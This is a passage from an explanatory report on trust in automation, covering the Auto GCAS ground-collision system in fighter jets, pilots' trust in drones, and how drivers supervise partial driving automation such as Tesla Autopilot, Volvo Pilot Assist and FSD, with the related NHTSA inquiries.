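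The last moment depends on how fast and how steeply the aircraft is diving. Over flat ground, with the wings already level and the speed constant, a recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before the last moment begins at a height of

$$h = 1.5\,v\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\gamma$ the angle of the dive, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $n$ the strength of the pull, which is 5. The first term is the height lost in the 1.5 seconds, and the second is the height lost while pulling out. The table gives the results for an aircraft flying at 560 mph.

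| Angle of dive | Height lost while pulling out | Height at which recovery begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 80 feet | 290 feet |
| 30° | 690 feet | 1,300 feet |
| 60° | 2,460 feet | 3,530 feet |

The formula leaves out the time the aircraft takes to roll upright and build up to 5 g, but it gives realistic answers. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 that was diving towards the Pacific at 42 degrees and about 800 mph in 2021 when its version of the system took over. The jet lost 2,790 feet of altitude before levelling out, and the formula gives 2,660.

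The table also shows why an alarm set to a fixed height works badly in a fighter. An alarm set to 1,300 feet would interrupt the pilot far too early in a shallow dive, but in a 60-degree dive it would go off too late for the aircraft to pull out. According to Niedober and colleagues, earlier efforts had measured danger by height above the ground, and measuring it by time was new.

### Acting late so that pilots leave it switched on

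Pilots can switch the system off, so it can save lives only if they are willing to fly with it on. Its designers followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots had turned off earlier ground warning systems over unnecessary warnings. A study for the US Department of Defense in 2005–06 found that those earlier systems had not reduced the rate of crashes into the ground.

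In 1997, the developers ran flight tests to find out when pilots would consider a recovery too early. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The ratings helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The tests showed that a recovery could begin up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment without seeming premature.

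No warning could meet that standard, because an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to react and begin a proper recovery. A warning that leaves enough time for this comes too early for the pilot's liking. The developers therefore automated the recovery, which removes the reaction time and also protects a pilot who has fainted.

Waiting this long makes small errors in the map or the predicted path matter more, because there is little time to spare. The developers designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the crashes in the historical record. A more cautious version that could prevent all of them would still save fewer lives if more than 2% of the pilots who were about to crash had switched it off out of annoyance.

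Because these crashes are rare, false alarms are especially harmful, as Parasuraman and Riley's argument about rare events would predict. Suppose 600 F-16s each fly 200 times a year, and the system saves about one of them a year. If it took control unnecessarily on just one flight in 10,000, it would do so about 12 times for every aircraft it saved. A pilot who heard about all 13 events could reasonably conclude that the system mostly gets in the way.

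Unlike a driver supervising a partly automated car, an F-16 pilot doesn't have to watch Auto GCAS while it is on standby. The pilot can override the system, but has already decided to rely on it by leaving it switched on.

### What the test pilots said

Two papers report what test pilots thought of the system before or around the time it entered the fleet. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) combined questionnaires and interviews with observation of test missions and social events. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) focused on what shaped the pilots' trust. Each had 15 participants, apparently the same people, so the second paper doesn't independently confirm the first.

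The test pilots trusted the system mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen for themselves. Air Combat Command reports that tests ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By a standard rule of thumb, a failure rate above about one in 560 pull-ups is therefore unlikely under the conditions tested. The tests don't show that the system would prevent 98% of crashes, because that also depends on whether its design covers the situations in which pilots crash.

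It also helped that the system recovered the way pilots are trained to, by leveling the wings and pulling up hard. Most were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, which is level 7 on a ten-level scale of automation. These pilots knew the system well, which may explain why they accepted this much automation in a profession that prizes self-reliance.

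The researchers asked the pilots to mark their trust on a graph like Lee and See's, and eleven did so, once for when they first encountered the system and once for the present. Their first marks tended to be well below the diagonal, in the region of undertrust, and their second marks just below it. Koltai and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to "healthy skepticism", which test pilots learn in training.

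The graph is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the pilots judged both the system's capability and their own trust. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still appear on the diagonal. The pilots also marked their starting points from memory. The graph shows that they felt their trust had caught up with what they believed the system could do, but checking whether those beliefs were correct requires the test results.

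Some pilots also said that, even before flying with the system, they had trusted it more because they respected the engineers and managers behind it. In Lee and See's terms, good performance, a familiar recovery and confidence in the designers' motives gave the pilots several bases for trust. But Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that test pilots who had helped to develop the system might judge it more kindly than others would.

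### Flying lower because the system is there

Some test pilots worried that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always save them might fly more aggressively and treat a safety system as a combat tool. Three of the 15 said having it would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. A flight-test director quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory warned pilots not to use the system "as a crutch" and to fly as if it weren't there.

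A display feature made this worry more concrete. When the system detects a possible collision, two arrowheads appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other, meeting when the automatic recovery begins. This gives the pilot a chance to pull up first, but it also shows how much closer to the ground they can go. Most pilots who tested the system during development wanted the arrowheads off by default, while most who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

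Flying lower isn't necessarily misuse, since a fighter pilot may have a good military reason for it. If the 98% figure held for every dangerous dive, pilots would have to get into more than 50 times as many such dives to be more likely to crash than without the system. But the figure comes from past accidents, in which pilots were not testing how low they could fly before the system stepped in. Pilots who get used to its protection may also keep flying lower in aircraft without the system.

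Others seemed more likely to undervalue the system. Several test pilots said it would be good for their colleagues but they didn't need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues also heard the saying that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". A pilot who thinks only poor pilots crash has little reason to leave the system on, even though excellent pilots can faint too.

### The field study

Once the system entered the fleet, researchers could question pilots who had not helped develop it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes the plan for a four-year study that would include a large survey and visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea.

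The online survey of 142 pilots measured trust by self-report. It asked about their attitudes to the system and about psychological factors that might explain those attitudes. The interviews covered how pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it, and whether it had changed how they flew.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) conclude from the first year's interviews that pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it appropriately. Their trust developed through healthy scepticism and evidence that the system worked reliably, such as lives saved. The researchers were surprised to find that the cue displayed before an activation could change how pilots fly in operations, which makes the test pilots' worry harder to dismiss.

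When something went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which helped preserve their trust. That trust can be well calibrated. If a sensor fails on one aircraft, a pilot has reason to distrust that aircraft's system until someone repairs it, but not the software in every other F-16. But pilots who blame the hardware out of habit would also explain away evidence of a software fault, which is just as dangerous in a dive.

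Trust apparently grew among both test pilots and fleet pilots as they learned more about the system, though not necessarily for every pilot or in every year. The study's interviews asked pilots how their opinions had developed, and people may remember their early doubts as stronger or weaker than they were. Repeating the survey could settle the matter only if the same pilots answered each time, because pilots move between squadrons and those with strong opinions may be more likely to reply.

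The survey also can't show what causes trust. If pilots who understand the system trust it more, understanding may build trust, or pilots who already trust the system may take more interest in how it works. A good instructor could also increase both understanding and trust within a squadron. Ho and colleagues also interviewed pilots, whose explanations of their own trust are informative but may be wrong.

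Koltai and colleagues propose an experiment in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the arrowheads and others without, and researchers would compare how low each group flew. The Air Force installed the system in some F-16s years before others, so it could also have checked whether pilots began to fly lower once they had it. It could have compared each squadron's flight recordings from before and after installation with those of squadrons still waiting for the system.

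### Trust from other pilots' stories

At the time of the survey, only about 12% of the pilots had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system from their training, their knowledge of its design and other people's accounts. Such accounts therefore matter more for this system than for a delivery robot that nurses can watch for themselves.

Some early stories about the system were false. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that it didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with it but had used a different system with a similar name. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it than when a manager or engineer did, so rumours among pilots may be hard to correct.

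Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun to install the system. Within four months of its introduction, the system had saved two other pilots. In a later case, a trainee fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the system was pulling the aircraft up. The Air Force Reserve Command reports that he and his instructor later visited the base in California where test pilots had proved the system, and met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died in 2001 in an F-16 that didn't have it.

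Stories like these are a sound reason to trust the system because they show that it works in real emergencies, but they give a one-sided picture of how often it works. A pilot who hears about every save and no failures can't tell whether the system prevents 98% of crashes or 70%. The pilot would also need to know how many aircraft hit the ground with the system on board. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, quotes an expert at the lab who said the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it. The expert had worked on the technology and may be biased, but crashes of this kind are hard to overlook.

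Ho and colleagues were also surprised when pilots said that activations did not harm a pilot's reputation. If being rescued were embarrassing, pilots would have a reason to keep quiet about it or switch the system off, and fewer of these stories would circulate.

### How many pilots the system has saved

Official counts differ slightly, partly because they come from different dates.

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
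|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory, latest save July 2020 | 10 F-16s | 11 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory, later undated page | 11 | 12 |
| Air Force Safety Center, April 2022 | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |
| Lockheed Martin, December 2026 | At least 12 F-16s | At least 13 |

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the higher of the laboratory's two counts. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports the Safety Center's figures. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes the newest numbers to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The extra pilot is presumably the second person in a two-seat aircraft.

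The count for F-16s up to 2022 is plausible. Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had about 2.6 of these F-16 accidents a year. In 2022 about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system, which would suggest about 1.7 saves a year if nothing else had changed. The count of twelve saves in seven and a half years works out to 1.6 a year. The comparison is rough because the fleet changed and installation took time. At the same rate, there should have been about seven more saves by December 2026, so Lockheed Martin's figure is probably out of date.

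The F-22 count is more debatable because its version of the system works differently. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, and the software treats it as an artificial floor. The Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one. In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot then recovered the aircraft. It was 1,540 feet above the sea and descending at 9,400 feet a minute, about ten seconds from impact. The Safety Center counts this as a save because the disoriented pilot hadn't noticed the danger, but nobody can know whether the pilot would have noticed it in time without the alert.

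### One unreliable drone among four

Fighter pilots may soon have to judge several machines at once. Earlier laboratory research found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Lyons and another team tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator.

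Each pilot flew six missions with four drones. The pilots had to watch the drones for errors, report anything unusual and choose one drone to strike a target on the ground. One drone was unreliable in four of the missions, and all the drones worked perfectly in the other two.

The unreliable drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the others, but it did increase the pilots' mental workload. In some missions, the researchers gave the drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no clear difference.

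Lyons says the result needs replication, and 13 pilots are too few to rule out a pull-down effect. If the researchers compared one average score per pilot, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting only a large effect, with a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.85 or more. The study also had no novices, so it can't show that experience protected the pilots.

It can also be reasonable to let one failure affect trust in similar machines. If four drones run the same software and a fault in it causes one to make an error, the other three may soon do the same. In the simulator, however, the other drones were reliable, so the pilots were right to keep trusting them.

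The pilots could also see which drone was making the errors. Most pilots had no such evidence about Auto GCAS, and some blamed it for the crash of an aircraft that didn't have the system. Trust may therefore be more likely to spread from one machine to another when people have to rely on what they hear. An experiment could test this by telling some pilots about a drone's failure and letting others see it.

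## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Partial driving automation needs constant supervision, unlike Auto GCAS, which a fighter pilot can forget about because it acts only in an emergency. The car stays in its lane, holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle in front, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 5. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) point out that these systems sometimes drift out of the lane, miss an object ahead or suddenly stop steering, and that none of them can replace the driver at any point.

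A driver who does nothing is relying on the car, just as a worker who leaves a parcel-sorting robot in control is relying on the robot. Because one error can kill, weighing the effort of checking against the harm from a missed error favours watching even a very reliable car.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem decades before such cars went on sale. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where engineers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to do whatever they couldn't automate.

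Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators watch more reliable equipment less closely because there is less to see. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without practice and an operator who hasn't been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that picture. Yet a person usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

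Her argument applies only partly to cars. Most drivers still drive by hand some of the time, so their skills have less chance to fade, and a road is less monotonous to watch than a panel of dials. But a driver may have two seconds to react, while a plant operator might have had minutes.

As in the medicine depot, people learn little about rare failures from experience. If a driver has to intervene urgently once every 10,000 miles on average, someone who drives 870 miles in a month with the automation on has about an 8% chance of having to do so even once ($1 - e^{-0.087} \approx 0.08$).

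### A month with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how drivers use such systems when nobody sets them a task. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 people who each used a Volvo S90 as their own car for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts watched video of motorway driving and counted drivers as distracted when something else occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming, holding a phone or pressing buttons in the car.

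Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the research, dividing the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering on more continuously, and group C after the second, which made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. For group C, the researchers also began recruiting regular motorway drivers and stressing the system's benefits in training. The figures come from the study's preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024).

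| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Distracted in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
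| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, but these increases are based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used the system for 36 minutes in total in the second half of the month and were distracted for about nine of them. A single episode, such as one driver eating breakfast, could account for much of that time. Group A's rise in hands-off driving was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than four minutes in the second half.

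IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Over the whole month, the hours and percentages in the table support this only for group C, which was distracted 32% of the time with the system and 17% without it. The figures were about 11% and 14% for group A, and 11% and 12% for group B. Groups A and B were more distracted with Pilot Assist only in the second half of the month.

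Group C provides the best evidence because it used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. From the first fortnight onwards, its drivers were distracted for about a third of the time they used it. They may still have changed in the same way as the other groups, only sooner. In the first fortnight they averaged two hours each with the system, compared with 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B, so if people relax after an hour or so of use, group C would have done so within that fortnight. Differences in training and software could also explain the contrast between the groups.

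Distraction also rose in manual driving in groups A and C over the month, so some of the increase probably came from getting used to the car. All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the month. If the more cautious drivers stopped using it, distraction would have risen among the remaining users even without any change in habits.

### Learning the timing of Tesla's reminders

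In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) gave 14 people with no experience of partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep their hands on the wheel. At the time, Autopilot checked this only with a sensor that detected turning force on the wheel.

If the sensor detected no force for a while, a blue light flashed on the central screen and a message told the driver to turn the wheel slightly. After up to 15 seconds, a tone sounded, followed by a double tone. At 60 mph, a car travels a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it. Otherwise, in the final stage, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

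| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Drivers locked out of Autopilot (total events) | 9 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the month went on but let fewer of them escalate. Although each reminder was shorter, drivers spent about 13% more time per mile under first-stage reminders. They seem to have learned how long they could do something else before they had to touch the wheel.

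Drivers can respond to a reminder with a quick nudge of the wheel without then watching the road. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth. Glances away from the road (other than at the screen) and activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. After a reminder ended, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week. Bainbridge had described a similar problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

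First-stage reminders drew drivers' eyes from the road to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a reminder, 56% during it and 74% once it ended.

The sensor was also an unreliable measure of whether people were following the rules. In about half the cases where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had a hand on the wheel before the reminder but presumably wasn't turning it enough. In 126 cases, the driver stopped the reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand.

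Drivers got these reminders about once every three miles. If urgent failures happen once in 10,000 miles, a driver gets thousands of chances to learn how the reminders work for each failure.

The safeguards still did some good, because the rate of escalated reminders fell by 64% and long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Mueller and colleagues suggest that reminders start earlier, escalate faster, and perhaps adapt to drivers who keep ignoring them.

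The analysis covers only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, and it has no comparison with manual driving. In a third of the first-stage cases, the video was too poor to tell where the driver was looking. The analysis is better evidence of how people learned to handle the reminders than of how attentive they were over a whole trip.

### Higher workload in the AAA study

A study sponsored by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, seems to point the other way. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) trained 30 people who were new to partial automation, each on one of five vehicles. The participants drove two stretches of motorway with the automation on and off, took the car home for six to eight weeks of ordinary driving under video observation, and then repeated the test.

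During the tests, the drivers pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, which is called a detection response task. Slow responses suggest that driving is taking up more of the driver's attention. By this measure, workload was higher with the automation on than off. After the weeks of practice, workload with the automation on had fallen, at least on the easier road. Recordings of brain activity did not show the same pattern.

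Strayer and colleagues suggest that the drivers paid more attention to the road when they had to supervise the car. They may have, since supervising an unfamiliar system takes effort. But a driver puzzling over the dashboard would also press the button slowly. The task measures how much attention is left over, so it can't by itself show what the driver was paying attention to.

The drivers' behaviour at home was closer to what IIHS found. Over the weeks, system warnings became more frequent and drivers did more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. They also said they felt more comfortable using the automation without watching it closely.

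The results fit together if drivers supervise carefully at first, especially in a test, and relax as they get used to the car. Someone wearing head sensors on a test drive has good reason not to use their phone, but on a familiar commute they may decide that the road is easy enough to look away. Drivers can also stop supervising because they find it tiring, so high workload in tests is consistent with distraction in everyday driving.

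The cause is still disputed. In the AAA study, multitasking rose by about the same amount whether or not the automation was available, so the drivers may just have become comfortable in the car. Group C in the Volvo study was roughly twice as distracted with Pilot Assist as without it, which is hard to explain by comfort with the car alone. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so on quiet stretches of road where they would have picked up a phone anyway.

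Drivers' trust, as the AAA questionnaires measured it, did not appear to affect how they rated their attention or whether they intended to use the system. But with only 30 drivers, a simple test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two-thirds of the time.

### How much distraction the automation can make up for

Being distracted is less dangerous if the car handles most hazards by itself. Let $H$ be the number of moments per 1,000 miles of manual driving when the driver must act to prevent a crash. Let $A$ be the number with the automation on, including any that the automation causes. If the driver is distracted for a share $d_M$ of manual driving and $d_A$ of automated driving, and misses a hazard only when distracted, the automation makes driving safer when

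$$A\,d_A < H\,d_M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{A}{H} < \frac{d_M}{d_A}$$

For group C, the right-hand side is about 17/32, or 0.53, so the automation would have to remove nearly half of these dangerous moments to break even. It might, because it brakes for slower traffic and keeps the car in its lane. But the formula doesn't account for drivers timing their distractions. They can put off eating until they are past a busy junction, but they can't foresee when the car will drift out of its lane.

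Reagan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation than without it. They also cite a 2023 study by Schwarz and colleagues in which researchers told drivers to stay alert for unexpected failures of the automation. The drivers took up other activities anyway and did not recover when the automation failed.

Both month-long studies used software that is now old. The Volvo drivers took part between 2016 and 2019, and the Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022. Newer systems may make fewer mistakes and monitor drivers better, but if Bainbridge's argument holds, fewer mistakes could also make drivers less watchful.

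### Steering without switching the system off

One way to keep drivers involved is to make it easier for them to step in. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allow cooperative steering, in which a driver can move the car to one side of the lane and the system keeps helping. Tesla's Autopilot switches off when the driver steers, and the driver has to turn it back on. General Motors' Super Cruise stops steering until the driver has returned the car to the centre of the lane.

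IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of these four systems. The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with owners of the other systems.

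| Scene | Would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Passing a pickup and trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. A 48% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of owners to 26%, or from 10% to about 5%.

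IIHS suggests that drivers put off steering when they will have to reactivate the system afterwards. This is plausible. A simple difference in the hands-on rules can't explain the result, because each side of the comparison included one system that allows hands-free driving and one that doesn't. Most owners thought their system was cooperative whether or not it was, so if the design affected their answers, it probably did so through habit rather than what they knew about the car.

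But people who buy Fords and Nissans may differ from people who buy Teslas and GM cars, and what people watching a video say they would do may not match what they do on the road. A better test would use the same car with cooperative steering on for some drivers and off for others. The Volvo study also gives reason for caution. Volvo's updates let drivers steer more before the system stopped helping, yet group C, which drove after both updates, was the most distracted.

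Drivers also take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, most of whom had both Autopilot and an early version of Tesla's system for city streets. These drivers switched the automation off when they expected it to fail, but also when it drove unnaturally, made passengers uncomfortable or embarrassed them in front of other drivers. Some avoided using it on unfamiliar roads or in bad weather.

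Similarly, the AAA drivers used automation less when driving was more demanding. Drivers may therefore be better at deciding when to switch the system on than at supervising it afterwards. However, the Tesla users came from online forums and may have known more about the system's weaknesses than most owners.

### Product names and what drivers expect

Mueller and colleagues suggest that product names, advertisements and a car's ability to steer for long periods may lead some people to expect the car to drive itself. Tesla's name for its city-street system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), seems especially likely to create that expectation. The company now adds the word "Supervised" and classes FSD as a Level 2 system that requires a fully attentive driver.

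A clearer name would probably help, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Volvo's drivers used the more modestly named Pilot Assist and had about 90 minutes of training, yet those in group C were still distracted a third of the time. People also know that such cars can fail, though they may not expect a failure in the next ten seconds. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that malfunction was the most common concern at every level of automation, even as people's preferences shifted towards Level 2.

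### Tesla and the US regulator

Since October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating traffic violations committed while FSD was engaged, including whether drivers had enough warning and time to respond. The inquiry, described in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covered about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes. In some incidents, the car drove through a red light, in at least a few cases after stopping completely. In others, it moved into an oncoming lane with little notice.

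An older inquiry concerns glare, fog and dust, which can blind the cameras that FSD depends on. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla had since begun work on an update that, by Tesla's own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes.

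NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, which *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes as a required step before a recall. The inquiry now covers 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek reported at the time that NHTSA was also examining how Tesla reports crashes.

The inquiry was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA sent Tesla further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that it was their job to step in. Better instructions could help drivers understand their job, but they need a timely alert to know when detection is impaired, because a driver who can see through glare can't tell whether the cameras can.

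The Tesla drivers in the month-long study took almost three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel. A car at 60 mph travels about 250 feet in that time. Even an attentive driver can't use an alert that comes just before impact. Bainbridge argued that when failures develop within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, engineers shouldn't build the system. FSD would meet that standard if it slowed down whenever its cameras could no longer see far enough, but it would first have to detect the problem, and NHTSA says it failed to do that.

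These incidents don't show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver, because NHTSA has published no matching mileage figures. In July it asked Tesla for monthly mileage under FSD, Autopilot and manual driving, which would help with the comparison.

The crash counts are uncertain too. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In the traffic-violation inquiry, NHTSA (2026) extended a deadline to February after Tesla reported that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. The Office of Senator Markey argued in a June 2026 letter that FSD safety data may omit some of the most serious crashes.

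Drivers' own accounts cannot replace vehicle records, because a driver facing blame for a crash has a reason to say that driver assistance was on. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver in a fatal Texas crash told deputies this, and it may be true.

### Rules on monitoring drivers

When the two month-long studies appeared as preprints in September 2024, the United States had no regulations on how these systems must keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's guidance on how cars should communicate with drivers dated from 2016, though the agency was collecting data on how well the safeguards work. IIHS had begun to rate the safeguards to push manufacturers to improve them. NHTSA's investigations can lead to a recall of one company's cars but don't set a standard for other companies.

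Reagan and colleagues recommend monitoring both the eyes and the hands. A force sensor misses a driver who is reading a phone with a knee against the wheel, but a camera would catch this. The camera would still not show whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. Regulators could test that more directly by having ordinary drivers use a system for several weeks, then staging a harmless failure on a closed track and counting how many notice in time.

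## How laboratory and field studies differ

In a laboratory study, researchers decide what the robot does and when it fails. In a field study, people meet the robot where they use it or would use it, and researchers mostly cannot control how or when it fails. These two kinds of research are usually separate, but a study could combine them by letting people use a car for several weeks and then staging a failure on a closed track.

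### What a laboratory gives

Random assignment is the main reason to use a laboratory. If researchers randomly decide who meets a faulty robot and who meets a working one, the two groups differ only by chance in age, experience and liking for robots. A large difference in behaviour then almost certainly comes from the faults. Hospitals don't assign robots to wards at random. The first ward to get one may have the keenest manager or the worst staff shortage, and either could affect how much the nurses use it.

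In a laboratory, researchers can also make robots fail on purpose. If a robot failed on average once in 1,000 decisions and a participant made a decision with it every 15 seconds, 1,000 decisions would take just over four hours, and more than a third of participants would still see no failures ($e^{-1} \approx 0.37$). Researchers therefore make robots fail far more often than anyone would tolerate at work. On the simulated labour ward, about half of the advice was bad.

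The high error rate in these experiments can change the behaviour that researchers want to study. People who see frequent errors have a reason to keep checking, whereas the operators Bainbridge described stopped watching because so little went wrong. The experiments may therefore overstate how well people would supervise a machine that rarely fails.

Other researchers can also repeat a laboratory experiment, whereas a real fire happens once, usually with nobody there to take measurements. Wagner and colleagues planned to run their virtual emergencies at Penn State and the University of California, Merced, to see whether students at the two universities behaved differently. The virtual emergency starts at the same point for everyone, and the equipment can record how tight a person's grip is, which may be a sign of fear.

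### What a laboratory takes away

Participants in a laboratory face no real danger and rarely get months of practice. Less obviously, they also have no colleagues around them, no other work to do and no real choice about whether to use the robot.

In the field, pilots heard about Auto GCAS from other pilots, and nurses could watch one another give up on a delivery robot. A laboratory participant who meets a robot alone for an hour has only their own impression, and can give the robot their full attention because they have nothing else to do. It isn't clear which way this extra attention biases the results. A busy nurse has less time to check a robot's work, but she also has less time to learn how to use it, so she may not use it at all.

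The freedom not to use a robot is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, because people who come to work with a robot generally do. At MultiCare, nurses could walk or send a canister through a tube instead, and they often did. An experiment could imitate this by giving people a second way to do each task and several other jobs to finish in the same hour.

### What a field study loses

In a field study, many factors vary together. The hospitals that dropped Moxi had lift problems, a competing delivery system in the walls and a labour dispute, and no one could remove one of these to see the effect of the others.

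In field studies, researchers often don't know the robot's failure rate, so, as with Moxi, they can't tell whether people's distrust is well calibrated.

Even complete field records can make a robot look more reliable than it is, because people may stop using it for tasks it often fails. Suppose a robot fails on 2% of trips along easy routes and 20% of trips that involve a lift, and nurses soon stop sending it by lift. The records will then show a failure rate of about 2%, and the nurses will appear to distrust a very reliable robot.

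Field samples are also smaller than they look. Nurses on one ward share a robot, a building and each other's stories, so their opinions aren't independent. If $n$ people work in groups of $m$, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

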